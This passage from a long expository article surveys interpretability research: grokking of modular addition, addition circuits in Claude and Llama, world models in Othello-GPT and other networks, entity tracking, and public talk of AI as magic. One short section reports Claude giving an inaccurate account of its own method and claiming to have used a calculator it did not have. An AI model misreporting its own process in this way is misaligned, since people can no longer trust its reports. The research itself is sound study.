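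2. The attention heads and the feed-forward part combine the coordinates of the two numbers using the standard identities for adding angles. If $\alpha$ is the angle for $a$ and $\beta$ is the angle for $b$, these are:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\,\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta)=\sin\alpha\,\cos\beta+\cos\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

3. The last weights give each possible answer $c$ a score based on $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, added up over several values of $k$. A cosine is largest when its angle is zero, so the correct answer gets the highest score.

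An ordinary clock, which adds modulo 12, shows how this works with easier numbers. Each hour is 30°. To add 8 and 7, the network would start from 240° and 210°:

$$\cos(240°+210°)=(-0.5)(-0.87)-(-0.87)(-0.5)=0$$

$$\sin(240°+210°)=(-0.87)(-0.87)+(-0.5)(-0.5)=1$$

The point with coordinates 0 and 1 is at 90°, which is 3 o'clock. But the read-out is a close call, because 2 and 4 are only 30° away and score 0.87 against 1 for the correct answer. A second circle, on which each hour is 150°, settles the matter:

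| Possible answer | Score, 30° circle | Score, 150° circle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 or 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0.00 |
| 1 or 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 8 or 10 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0.00 |

The second circle also has near misses, at 8 and 10, but the first circle rules them out, so only the correct answer scores well on both.

With 113 positions, a single slow circle would be almost useless, since the correct answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five faster circles, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and its neighbours about −2.

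The evidence for this circuit is unusually complete. Of the 512 neurons in the feed-forward part, 433 respond mainly to one of the five frequencies. Removing the key frequencies from the network's output reduced its accuracy to chance. Removing everything else cut the error by 70%, so the remnants of memorisation had only been adding to the error.

### What happens before the jump

Nanda and colleagues also used the five frequencies to examine earlier stages of training. In the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training sums and did not use these frequencies. Over the next 8,000 passes, it relied on them more and more, even for sums it had already memorised, but its error on unseen sums barely changed. The sudden improvement came only after that, as the memorised answers faded.

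Someone who tested the network on unseen sums after 9,000 passes would have concluded that it had only memorised answers. Its weights already held most of the circuit, but the memorised answers had more influence on its output.

The switch depended on weight decay, a penalty that shrinks all the weights slightly at every update. The circuit uses smaller weights than the stored answers do, so the penalty favours it once both can solve the training sums. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks never generalised on this task. Ordinary pretraining favours simple solutions only weakly, so it may not push a large model towards a rule in the same way. With enough training data, the delay disappeared, and the network improved on seen and unseen sums at the same time.

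Other small networks learn other rules. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews evidence that changing the training settings can produce a qualitatively different mechanism for the same task. Researchers can also miss a rule by looking for the wrong one. Networks that learned to multiply modulo a prime seemed to use a messy mixture of all frequencies, until *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) showed that they turn multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, their product is $3^5$, which is 5. Multiplying the numbers adds their exponents, which a network can put on circles as before. The frequencies had looked messy because the numbers were sorted by size instead of by exponent.

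### When a network is large enough to grok

*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) found that some networks with enough room to memorise their training data do not grok. Song and Ye trained small transformers of many sizes on modular division, using half of all possible cases. For the prime 113, that is 6,328 cases, and storing the answers would take about 43,000 bits. They measured a capacity of about 0.785 bits per weight, so a network would need about 55,000 weights to store all the answers.

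The smallest networks failed on both the training cases and the others. The smallest to succeed on both had slightly fewer than the estimated 55,000 weights, which suggests that they had learned something more compact than a table. Somewhat larger networks had room for the table but still generalised without memorising first. Only networks above a certain size memorised first and generalised later.

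Song and Ye explain this as a race between memorising and generalising. They measured how long each network took to generalise, and how long it took to memorise the same amount of information when the answers were random. Larger networks do both faster, but memorising speeds up more, so grokking should begin at about the size where memorising becomes faster than generalising. Across ten primes, the predicted sizes fell in almost the same order as the observed ones, but were about 48% too high.

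The fitted formulas also predicted that no network of any size would grok consistently for primes above about 168. This was roughly right. Networks still grokked consistently at 173, 181 and 191, but not at 193, 197 or 199.

So not every network has to memorise before it learns a rule, and a network's size can determine which comes first. The experiments cover only small networks on modular arithmetic, and the exact size at which the order switches depends on the training settings. We can't infer from them at what size a language model would learn ordinary addition.

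### Two paths to 95

Sums are scattered among the trillions of tokens of other text that a language model is trained on, and nobody continues the training until the model has a clean circuit for them. The Anthropic researchers who traced the route from Dallas to Austin also studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=" and found two paths running in parallel.

One path works with rough sizes. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92. The other path uses only the last digits. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activates a feature for sums that end in 5. Neither path can give the answer alone, but 95 is the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

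Part of this is storage, since the last-digit path uses a memorised addition table for single digits. But that table has only 100 entries, compared with 10,000 for all sums up to 99 + 99, and the model uses it in very different settings. The feature for 6 + 9 was also active in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year of publication. The journal's volumes count up from 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, Claude's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. The 6 + 9 feature was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period of about 39 minutes had started at minute 6.

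*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes the two paths as a coalition of heuristics. That description fits the first path, which is only approximate, better than the second, which is an exact rule for the last digit of any sum.

### Heuristics or trigonometry?

Two studies of similar models reached conclusions that seem to conflict. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-J. About 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers were enough to account for most of the performance. Each neuron seemed to follow a simple pattern. For "226 − 68 =", for example, one neuron responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number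 is even, or when the result has a particular remainder. Many small increases add up to give the correct answer, 158, the highest score.

Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one such pattern. They then switched off all the neurons for one heuristic at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%, on the problems that heuristic should help with, and by less on other problems. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than memorised answers or a robust algorithm.

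Llama 3 8B's mistakes are consistent with this account. The problems it got wrong had at least as many relevant neurons as those it got right, but these neurons contributed slightly less to the correct answer. Some neurons failed to activate on problems that matched their pattern. In Pythia, a model with public snapshots from throughout its training, heuristics accounted for most of the accuracy from the earliest snapshot that could do arithmetic well, and there was no sign of a late switch to a rule.

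Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of numbers up to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of them right. Their vectors for a number $a$ follow a shape that combines a straight line with several circles:

$$\text{helix}(a)=C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \dots\right]^{\top},\quad T=2,5,10,100$$

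The matrix $C$ places these nine values in the model's much longer vector. The period $T$ is how far one counts to go once round the circle, so the circle with period 10 records the last digit and the one with period 2 records whether the number is even. The line records the number's overall size.

To test whether GPT-J uses this shape, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a sum with the wrong first number and inserted the vector for the right one. This raised the score of the right answer by 8.34. Inserting the nine-value approximation instead raised it by 7.21, and inserting a smooth curve with as many terms raised it by 3.09. GPT-J's attention heads bring both numbers' helices to the last token, feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. Nanda's small network uses a similar method. But Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the step that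 adds the angles, and they think GPT-J may combine this method with others.

The two accounts overlap more than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to every even result looks like a heuristic on its own, but it also marks one position on a circle with period 2. Claude's feature for sums that end in 5 likewise marks one position on a circle with period 10. A set of such neurons could be separately learned tricks or parts of one method, depending on how well they fit together.

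*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) gives the best evidence so far that, for addition, they do fit together. To answer a question such as "what month is six months after August?", Llama 3.1 8B converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. It does this even though it represents months on a circle with 12 positions and could have moved six places round it. It uses the same mechanism for weekdays, hours and plain sums.

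Much of the computation happens in 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's feed-forward neurons. They form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and the neurons in each group together indicate the sum's position on a circle with that period. Switching off the 28 neurons cut accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the layer's other feed-forward neurons cut it only to 86%.

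When Feucht and colleagues moved the internal result of the August question into an unrelated sum, the model answered 14, or sometimes 114. The two numbers have the same position on each of the six circles.

Researchers still disagree. Nikankin and colleagues tested four operations on numbers up to 1,000 and found that nearly half of the neurons important for each operation mattered only for that operation. The helix also fits addition better than it fits integer division or multiplication by 1.5. The trigonometric account now has stronger support for sums of small numbers, though it has to allow for neurons that don't respond when they should. Heuristics are the better-supported explanation for multiplication and division.

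All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and Feucht and colleagues caution that the mechanism they found may be specific to Llama 3.1 8B. Stronger models may add differently, and they often write out their working or use a calculator.

### The model's own account of its method

After Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 95, the researchers asked how it got that answer. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. But the trace of how it produced 95 showed the same two paths as before, with no carrying.

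Claude learned to add and learned to explain addition in different ways. Training shaped the weights that produce sums because they reduced error, whereas the explanation follows the many explanations by people in the training text. Nothing in that process requires the two to match. (People are not so different. As Anthropic points out, even neuroscientists don't know all the details of how their own brains work.)

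A model can know a rule well enough to explain it without using it, so an explanation of this kind is weak evidence of how the model reached its answer. It is better evidence that the model knows the rule, since Claude stated the schoolbook method correctly and applied it to the right digits.

Steps that a model writes down before it answers are a different case, because they are in the context and can affect what it writes next. In another test, the answer depended on the square root of 0.64, and the trace showed that Claude computed the square root of 64, as its written steps implied. When it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute directly, it claimed to have used a calculator it didn't have. Written steps can be part of the computation, but to find out whether they were, researchers have to examine the model's internals or change the steps and see what happens to the answer.

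### Chiang's test

Chiang took GPT-3's mistakes with long sums as a sign that it had not learned the principles of arithmetic. This inference assumes that a model either has the rules or lacks them, and that we can tell which from its mistakes.

The second assumption is the weaker one. Llama 3.1 8B gets some questions about months wrong, such as which month comes 20 months after October. When Feucht and colleagues moved its internal result into a plain sum, they found that in 63% of such cases it had added correctly but gone wrong in converting the sum back into a month. Nanda's network also failed on unseen sums when it had already built most of its circuit. Mistakes show that a model is unreliable, but not that it has no rule. Correct answers don't prove that it has one either, because a bag of heuristics can get most sums right.

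The first assumption doesn't specify which rules count. Carrying is a rule for digits, but Llama 3 receives 226 as a single token. A model also writes an answer from the first digit to the last, while carries move from the last digit to the first. Nikankin and colleagues note that models that receive one digit at a time might work differently. Addition on circles is also a genuine rule, and it suits a network better, but its range can be narrow. Nanda's network is almost perfect on its 113 numbers but can't take any other number as input.

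The test has no single yes-or-no answer, because the result depends on what counts as passing. If a model must have one procedure for sums of any length, GPT-3 failed, and none of these studies shows that a later model passes without writing out its working. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B do pass if it is enough to have found structure in arithmetic beyond stored answers, because they reuse the same components for sums, dates and times.

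Chiang also inferred from GPT-3's arithmetic that its grasp of other subjects was probably superficial. That inference is hard to defend, because the same model can use different methods even for addition and multiplication.

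## World models: does a model represent what the text is about?

Most text is about something beyond the page, such as a room, a journey or a game, and readers keep track of it as they go. If a character in a story takes the only key out of a box that held nothing else, readers conclude that the box is empty, even if no sentence states it. A language model might complete "The box is now" with "empty" because it has kept track of what was in the box, or because "empty" often follows those words.

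A language model has a world model of a situation if it meets three conditions:

- **State.** Its internal activity represents how things stand. Different descriptions of the same situation lead to the same representation, and different situations lead to different ones.
- **Change.** The representation follows events, according to the rules that govern the situation.
- **Use.** The model relies on the representation to produce its output, so altering the representation alters the output to match.

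On familiar text, a model that relies on word statistics can give the same answers as one that represents the situation, so researchers need cases where similar words describe different situations. For example, a story in which someone takes the key out of a box and then puts it back uses nearly the same words as one in which the key stays out, but the box isn't empty at the end.

We can write $\phi(x)$ for the state of things after a text $x$. If $\phi(x)=\phi(x')$, the same things can happen next after either text. Nobody can write down $\phi$ for ordinary prose, so much of the research uses games and maps, where a short program can compute it.

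### Othello from lists of moves

Othello is a two-player board game played with black and white discs on an 8×8 grid. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show which discs are black and which are white.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in transcripts of 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each of its 60 tokens stood for a square that players can fill. The network received neither the board nor the rules, and the tokens did not indicate which squares are neighbours. In new games, its most probable move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

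Memorizing games can't explain this. The researchers trained another copy of the model without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible first moves, and its error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to tell from the network's activity whether each square was black, white or empty. A linear probe, which can only add up weighted activity, always got at least 20% of the squares wrong. A probe with an extra layer got as few as 1.7% wrong, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. But as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, a probe this powerful might be working out the board for itself instead of reading it from the network.

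Li and colleagues tested whether the network uses the board by picking one square and adjusting the activity, from the middle layers onwards, until the probe's reading of that square changed. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of mistakes was 0.12, against 2.68 without the intervention. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could reach the altered board, and the average was 0.06, against 2.59. The training games can't have contained these positions, so similarity to stored games is a poor explanation of the result.

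The linear probe had failed because it looked for the wrong property. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network represents a disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, not as black or white. This suits a network that predicts both players' moves, because the same rule then applies on every turn. Let $m$ be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let $t$ be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc's colour, with +1 for black and −1 for white, is

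$$c=m\times t$$

A linear probe can add but not multiply, so it can read $m$ from the activity but not $c$.

When squares were labelled "mine", "yours" or "empty", linear probes classified up to 99.6% of them correctly. Adding one vector at each layer was now enough to change a disc's owner in the network's representation, with an average of 0.10 mistakes. The network also represents which discs have just changed colour. Subtracting that information shifted its predictions towards the board without the change, though less reliably, averaging 0.49 mistakes compared with 1.69 without the subtraction.

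Some discs keep their first colour, so a probe could still score fairly well if the network recorded only who had played on each square. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore compared the probes with summaries of the moves that ignore colour changes. It concluded that the case for a world model is strongest when the labels are relative to the player about to move.

The result also appears in other network designs. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and found that they learned similar representations of the board.

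### How the network works out the board

Othello-GPT can't update the board one move at a time, as a programmer would, because a game has up to 60 moves and the network has eight layers. It finishes computing the board for one move in its later layers, and the early layers can't use that result when they process the next move.

Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, concluded that the network combines many local rules, much as some models seem to do in arithmetic. One rule is roughly "if the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent". This rule is sometimes wrong, but later layers usually correct the errors. Some neurons respond to how far the game has progressed, which helps because corners are rarely legal moves early on. The researchers also found neurons that detect, fairly accurately, about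 90% of the 1,036 disc patterns that can make a move legal.

In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search. Short rules described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer well. The researchers then switched off the neurons for one pattern at a time. On squares away from the centre, this reduced a move's probability to almost zero in 7.7% of the cases where that pattern made the move legal, compared with 0.8% where another pattern did. So the neurons contribute to the predictions, but in most cases other parts of the network could make up for their loss.

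A commenter on the post by Lin and colleagues questioned its contrast between heuristics and an algorithm. Even a simple program for finding legal moves performs a long series of local checks. If a network performs those checks all at once, they can look like a mass of unrelated rules. This is a good reason not to treat local rules as proof that there is no algorithm. But many of the rules that Lin and colleagues found give answers that are only probably right, and the network makes rare mistakes that a correct program wouldn't.

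The heuristics help to explain how the network produces a representation of the board, so they don't count against that representation either. They do count against the stronger claim in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), which treats Othello-GPT as having learned a hidden model of both the board and the rules. There is much better evidence that the network represents the board than that it represents anything like the rules as a person would state them. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often computes the legal moves before it has finished computing the board. It seems to have shortcuts for positions with few empty squares, although changing the represented board still changes its predictions at that stage.

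Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) studied the rules more directly in *From States to Dynamics*. They inserted illegal moves into games and found that probes could distinguish them from legal ones. The probes could also identify whether a move was on an occupied square, trapped no discs or was out of turn. The network's activity also tends to shift by an unusual amount at an illegal move, but this signal is weak. Given one illegal and one legal move, it ranks them correctly about 68% of the time. The researchers haven't yet tested whether the network uses this information to choose moves.

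### Good directions and an impossible map

Li and colleagues first judged Othello-GPT by how often its next move was legal. That test can mislead, as a simple game shows. Two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until all are full. A program that picks a column at random uses no information about the board, but its choice is legal in more than 99% of possible positions.

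*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to argue for testing longer continuations. A model should allow the same continuations after any two sequences that lead to the same state. If the sequences lead to different states, it should identify the continuations that are possible after only one of them.

They applied these tests to transformers trained on routes through Manhattan. Each sequence gave a starting point, a destination and a series of directions such as "north" or "east". One transformer learned from the shortest routes and another from random walks. A third, trained on slightly altered shortest routes, behaved much like the first. In the table, 1 is a perfect score.

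| Test | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Next turn is possible | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Probe identifies the current intersection | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Same continuations from the same state | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Finds continuations that separate different states | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Whole route is valid | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Whole route is valid, 1% of turns replaced | 0.69 | 0.99 |
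| Whole route is valid, 10% of turns replaced | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| Whole route is valid, 50% of turns replaced | 0.00 | 0.97 |

The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time between pairs of points that were not in its training data. But when the researchers occasionally replaced its chosen turn with another possible one, as if a street were closed, it often failed to reach the destination.

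They also tried to draw the street map implied by the random-walk network's directions. The result had streets running in impossible directions and crossing over other streets. Random errors alone wouldn't have this effect, because correct routes with random errors added at the same rate gave a map much closer to the real one.

But the impossible map is less damaging than it looks, because it came from the network that handled detours well. That network evidently represents its location well enough to find a way, even though it doesn't treat all routes to the same intersection as equivalent. The network trained on shortest routes has a more serious problem. A probe can usually find the current location in its activations, but the network can't use that information to recover from a wrong turn.

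Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast between two versions of Othello-GPT. The one trained on random games passed both tests and still made legal moves after some of its moves were replaced. The one trained on championship games failed, although its next moves were usually legal. Random sequences visit more unusual states, which probably helps. But randomness may not be the only cause. In both cases the random data set was also much larger, and the random-walk network was larger than the one trained on shortest routes.

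### Planets and the inductive bias probe

If a model has learned the state of a system, it should be able to use that state for new tasks. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, test this with what they call an inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to extrapolate in one way rather than another when the data allow several. Despite its name, the method doesn't read anything from the internal activity. It works as follows:

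1. Choose a possible world model, which gives a state $\phi(x)$ for every sequence $x$.
2. Invent a task whose answer depends only on the state. For Othello, this could mean giving each board a label of 0 or 1 at random.
3. Train the network briefly on a small set of examples, $D$, and record its answers $\hat m_D(x)$ for other sequences.
4. Repeat this with many invented tasks and compare the answers.

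The first measure is how often the network gives the same answer for sequences that lead to the same state. The second is how often it gives different answers for sequences that lead to different states:

$$\text{respects state}=P\big(\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x')\mid\phi(x)=\phi(x')\big)$$

$$\text{distinguishes state}=P\big(\hat m_D(x)\neq\hat m_D(x')\mid\phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\big)$$

Both are needed, because a network that always answers 1 would respect every state and distinguish none. (The published scores rescale these so that 1 is perfect.)

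For planets, the state consists of masses, relative positions and velocities. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, with each planet's coordinates as tokens. It predicted new orbits with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 would be perfect. But on the invented tasks it often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

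The researchers then trained it further to predict the force on a planet. Newton's law is

$$F\propto\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the two bodies and $r$ is the distance between them. A program that searches for formulas found a different one for each sample of the network's predictions. In one sample the force depended on $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, with no mention of distance. When the researchers gave a simple method the true states, the same search recovered Newton's law every time. A planet's orbit reveals almost nothing about its own mass, which could have made the test unfair, but the network also received two correct force values from each test orbit.

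These results show that the network couldn't readily apply Newton's law. They don't show that it had no world model, because the probe can only test for a model that the researchers specify. Kepler, for example, could predict the planets' motion from the shape of their orbits without knowing about forces.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that what a network represents depends on how it receives its data. The original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 tokens that were unrelated at the start of training, and it never learned accurately which were close together. When Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training to make the predictions more stable, the networks learned recognisable physics. A network given 100 past positions represented the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly and the forces less well,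 while the reverse was true of a network given only two.

The network with the longer context also made better predictions. So a transformer can learn a good model of orbits that isn't Newton's, and training for accurate prediction may even favour such a model. Liu and colleagues think only a Newtonian model would generalise to radically new cases. That seems plausible, but they didn't test it. Their evidence comes from linear probes, without interventions.

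A network can score low on the inductive bias probe and still have a useful representation of an Othello board. A transformer trained on the game scored 0.70 for respecting state and 0.62 for distinguishing it, while the same design without Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84. But when both networks were trained to predict which colour had more discs, the one trained on Othello got 96% right and the other 75%.

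### Models trained on general text

Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) provide the best behavioural evidence that language models track objects in ordinary prose, in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*. They wrote short stories in which characters move objects between places, then asked where one object had ended up. When people had to type the place, their accuracy fell from 87% on the simplest stories to 65% on those with three objects. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B stayed near 100%. Even a base model with 410 million weights reached the human level when the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to possible endings. Using made-up words or unlikely objects changed the results little, so the models weren't just guessing where such things usually are.

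The people had only 40 seconds to read each story, and all the changes were simple moves. The format also matters. In earlier research by Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster, models trained mainly on text, even one with 175 billion weights, failed completely at a drier task about the contents of numbered boxes.

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines the internal states of models doing the box task. A typical prompt lists the contents of seven boxes, describes a few changes such as "Put the watch into Box 1", and ends with "Box 1 contains the". CodeLlama 13B did not seem to keep a running record of all the boxes. Probes should have been able to read each object's location from such a record, but for objects mentioned in the prompt they were right less than 30% of the time. Probes for detecting only whether an object was in the box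 named at the end of the prompt were right nearly 90% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Llama 3.1 70B worked in much the same way.

So these models gather the relevant facts when they reach the question, rather than updating a picture of the boxes as they read. This works because the whole text is still in the context. But to deal with "Remove the jar from Box 2", the model attaches a tag to "jar" that makes it less likely as an answer for any box, which should cause mistakes if the jar later turns up somewhere else. Tang and colleagues used the mechanism to predict several kinds of mistake, which the models did make, and cancelling the tag fixed some of them.

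Whether this counts as a world model depends on how strictly we read the definition, but I would call it a partial one, built on demand. The model represents the state of the box in question and uses it. But it doesn't follow the changes one by one, and its substitute for the rule about removing things is wrong in some cases.

Other tests of general models are less favourable. In their 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues gave language models puzzles about how three people are seated. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution. But when two sets of clues allowed the same seating arrangements, it often accepted a further clue after one set but not the other. In the later study of orbits, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly did badly at filling in missing forces from ten known values. That test covered only five solar systems, and the models weren't told that the numbers were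 forces.

Models also represent space. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) cites work that found geographical coordinates in models' activity, and other work that found their tracking of changing states fragile. The two findings are compatible, because a model can recall a city's fixed location but has to work out what a box contains from the story.

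There are several reasons to be careful about applying results from Othello or taxi routes to such models:

- **What prediction requires.** Othello-GPT needs much of the board at every move. In a story, most words don't depend on what is in Box 5, so a model has little reason to keep that information ready.
- **What the text mentions.** The box task names each object and each change. Tang and colleagues suspect that this makes it easier to look back than to keep a running record, unlike in small networks that other researchers trained to track states step by step.
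- **Spare capacity.** Lin and colleagues warn that Othello-GPT may be far too large for its task, which leaves room for thousands of narrow rules.
- **Breadth of training.** A network trained only on shortest routes has no examples of recovering from a wrong turn. General text contains plenty of mistakes, corrections and explanations.

Some of these differences favor small networks and others favor large models, so a small network's success or failure doesn't establish whether a large model will succeed. Most of the general models in these studies also date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones can keep track of changes by writing out intermediate steps.

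### Can a compressed text contain a world model?

A world model can help a program compress text. In the game with seven columns, a program that ignores the board needs $\log_2 7\approx2.81$ bits to encode each random move. Once a column is full, a program that counts the pieces in each column needs only $\log_2 6\approx2.58$. This saves only 0.22 bits a move, and only near the end of the game. Training on prediction therefore rewards a representation of the board, but the reward can be very small.

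This helps to explain why world models are often partial. Vafa and colleagues trained an Othello network further to output the whole board. Even when it got some discs wrong, the legal moves on its board often matched those on the real one. In terms of lossy compression, error was measured on the next move, and the network had lost details of the board that hardly affected that move.

The link with compression also makes probes harder to interpret. Beckmann and Queloz consider a sceptic who points out that any efficient compression of data will contain variables that correlate with whatever produced the data. Finding such a variable doesn't alone show that the model represents anything, so they also require the variable to play a causal role in the model's behaviour. The board state encoded in Othello-GPT meets that requirement, because changing it changes the moves the model predicts.

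The gaps in a partial world model depend on the training data as well as on the measure of error. The shortest routes through Manhattan never included a detour, so a network trained on them could be completely wrong about what to do after a detour without increasing its training error.

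## "Magic" and "only predicting the next word": two opposite errors

When people call a language model magic, they can mean at least four different things:

- that they feel wonder at what it produces
- that nothing explains how it works
- that abilities appear suddenly as models grow, with no warning from smaller ones
- that something so mysterious must have a mind

Wonder is a feeling, so researchers can measure it with a questionnaire, but nothing they find inside a model could refute it. Chollet's remark about "pure magic" is of this kind. The other two beliefs are testable. A working explanation would refute the belief that models can't be explained, and steady, predictable improvement would refute the belief that their abilities appear suddenly.

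Our inability to explain how a model does something is a poor reason to conclude that it has a mind. For most of a century nobody could explain how aspirin relieves pain, but that was no evidence that aspirin has a mind. Explaining how a model does something also doesn't show that the model does it without understanding, just as a complete account of a person's brain wouldn't show that the person understands nothing.

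### Who finds AI magical

Seven studies in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) mostly found that people who know less about AI are keener to use it. Of 301 people the researchers asked online, 64% expected the opposite, and all 36 executives they surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at knowledgeable customers.

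One study compared 27 countries. When one country's AI skills score was twice another's, its share of people with favourable views of AI products was about 6 percentage points lower, or about 4 after adjusting for human development. In the other six studies, people took a test of 17 or 25 questions about AI and reported how much they used it or would like to. The table shows how receptivity to AI, mostly measured on scales of 1 to 5 or 1 to 7, changed with each extra correct answer.

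| Participants | Measure of receptivity | Change per correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 234 US students | Would use AI for written assignments | −0.05 |
| 401 people online | Used AI tools in the past six months | −0.09 |
| 1,006 people, representative of the US | Prefer AI to a person for five tasks | −0.10 |
| 1,000 people online | Interest in AI products | −0.04 |
| 1,099 people online | Prefer AI to a person for 26 tasks | −0.05 |
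| 1,006 people online | Prefer AI for tasks that seem to need human traits | −0.12 |
| (same study) | Prefer AI for other tasks | +0.08 |

People in the representative sample also rated seven statements, such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry", on a scale from 1 to 7. Each extra correct answer was associated with a drop of 0.09 in this magic score. In the statistical analysis, the sense of magic accounted for between 0.01 and 0.03 of the 0.10 drop in receptivity, leaving most of the drop unexplained.

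In the study of interest in AI products, people who knew less about AI felt more awe, but they also rated it as less capable and feared it more. So people can find AI magical without overestimating it. Tully and colleagues measured what people knew rather than teaching them, so the results can't show that a course on AI would make anyone less keen. The last study varied the tasks, and the link between knowing less and being keener on AI reversed for tasks that don't seem to need human traits. This fits the idea that people find AI magical when it does something they thought only a person could do.

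### Magic among the experts

Experts use the word "magic" as well. *Enchanted Determinism* (Campolo and Crawford, 2020) quotes Stuart Russell, a leading computer scientist, who called the success of deep learning (training networks with many layers) "still a kind of magic" because theory couldn't yet explain it. Ali Rahimi of Google compared the field to alchemy.

Campolo and Crawford contrast this with what the sociologist Max Weber called disenchantment, the modern belief that no mysterious forces are at work and that people can in principle master everything by calculation. Deep learning consists entirely of calculation, yet experts can't fully explain its results. Campolo and Crawford use the term "enchanted determinism" for talk that presents such systems as beyond scientific understanding yet able to detect the truth about people's identities, emotions and characters. One of their examples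 is the attempt to infer sexual orientation from photographs of faces. They argue that such talk protects developers from responsibility, because nobody can be asked to justify a decision that is supposedly both inexplicable and correct.

Each half of that combination needs its own evidence. A system's opacity is no reason to trust its verdicts, and a high test score doesn't show that the system's reasons are good.

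Similar talk was still common among technologists in 2026. *Toward a phenomenology of mystification* (2026), an ethnography of computer scientists and engineers, describes their attitude to magic as ambivalent and identifies a practical source for it: generative models are so opaque that experiments are often the only way to study them. In this modest sense of the word, a chemist could also call an unexplained reaction magic.

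*The magic of AI* (2026) introduces a set of articles on the subject in the same anthropology journal. It makes the bolder claim that AI's apparent autonomy is less a property of the technology than a belief that people sustain together, and that this belief hides the human labour behind the systems. Such a belief may well explain why people defer to AI, but it can't explain why Llama 3.1 8B adds correctly, since that doesn't depend on what anyone believes.

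People also sometimes make AI seem magical on purpose. Making Science Public's *Making and unmaking AI metaphors and magic* describes an analysis of 52 student design projects in Delft, most of which made AI seem more magical. Students who presented AI as a supernatural being tended to engage less with the technology.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

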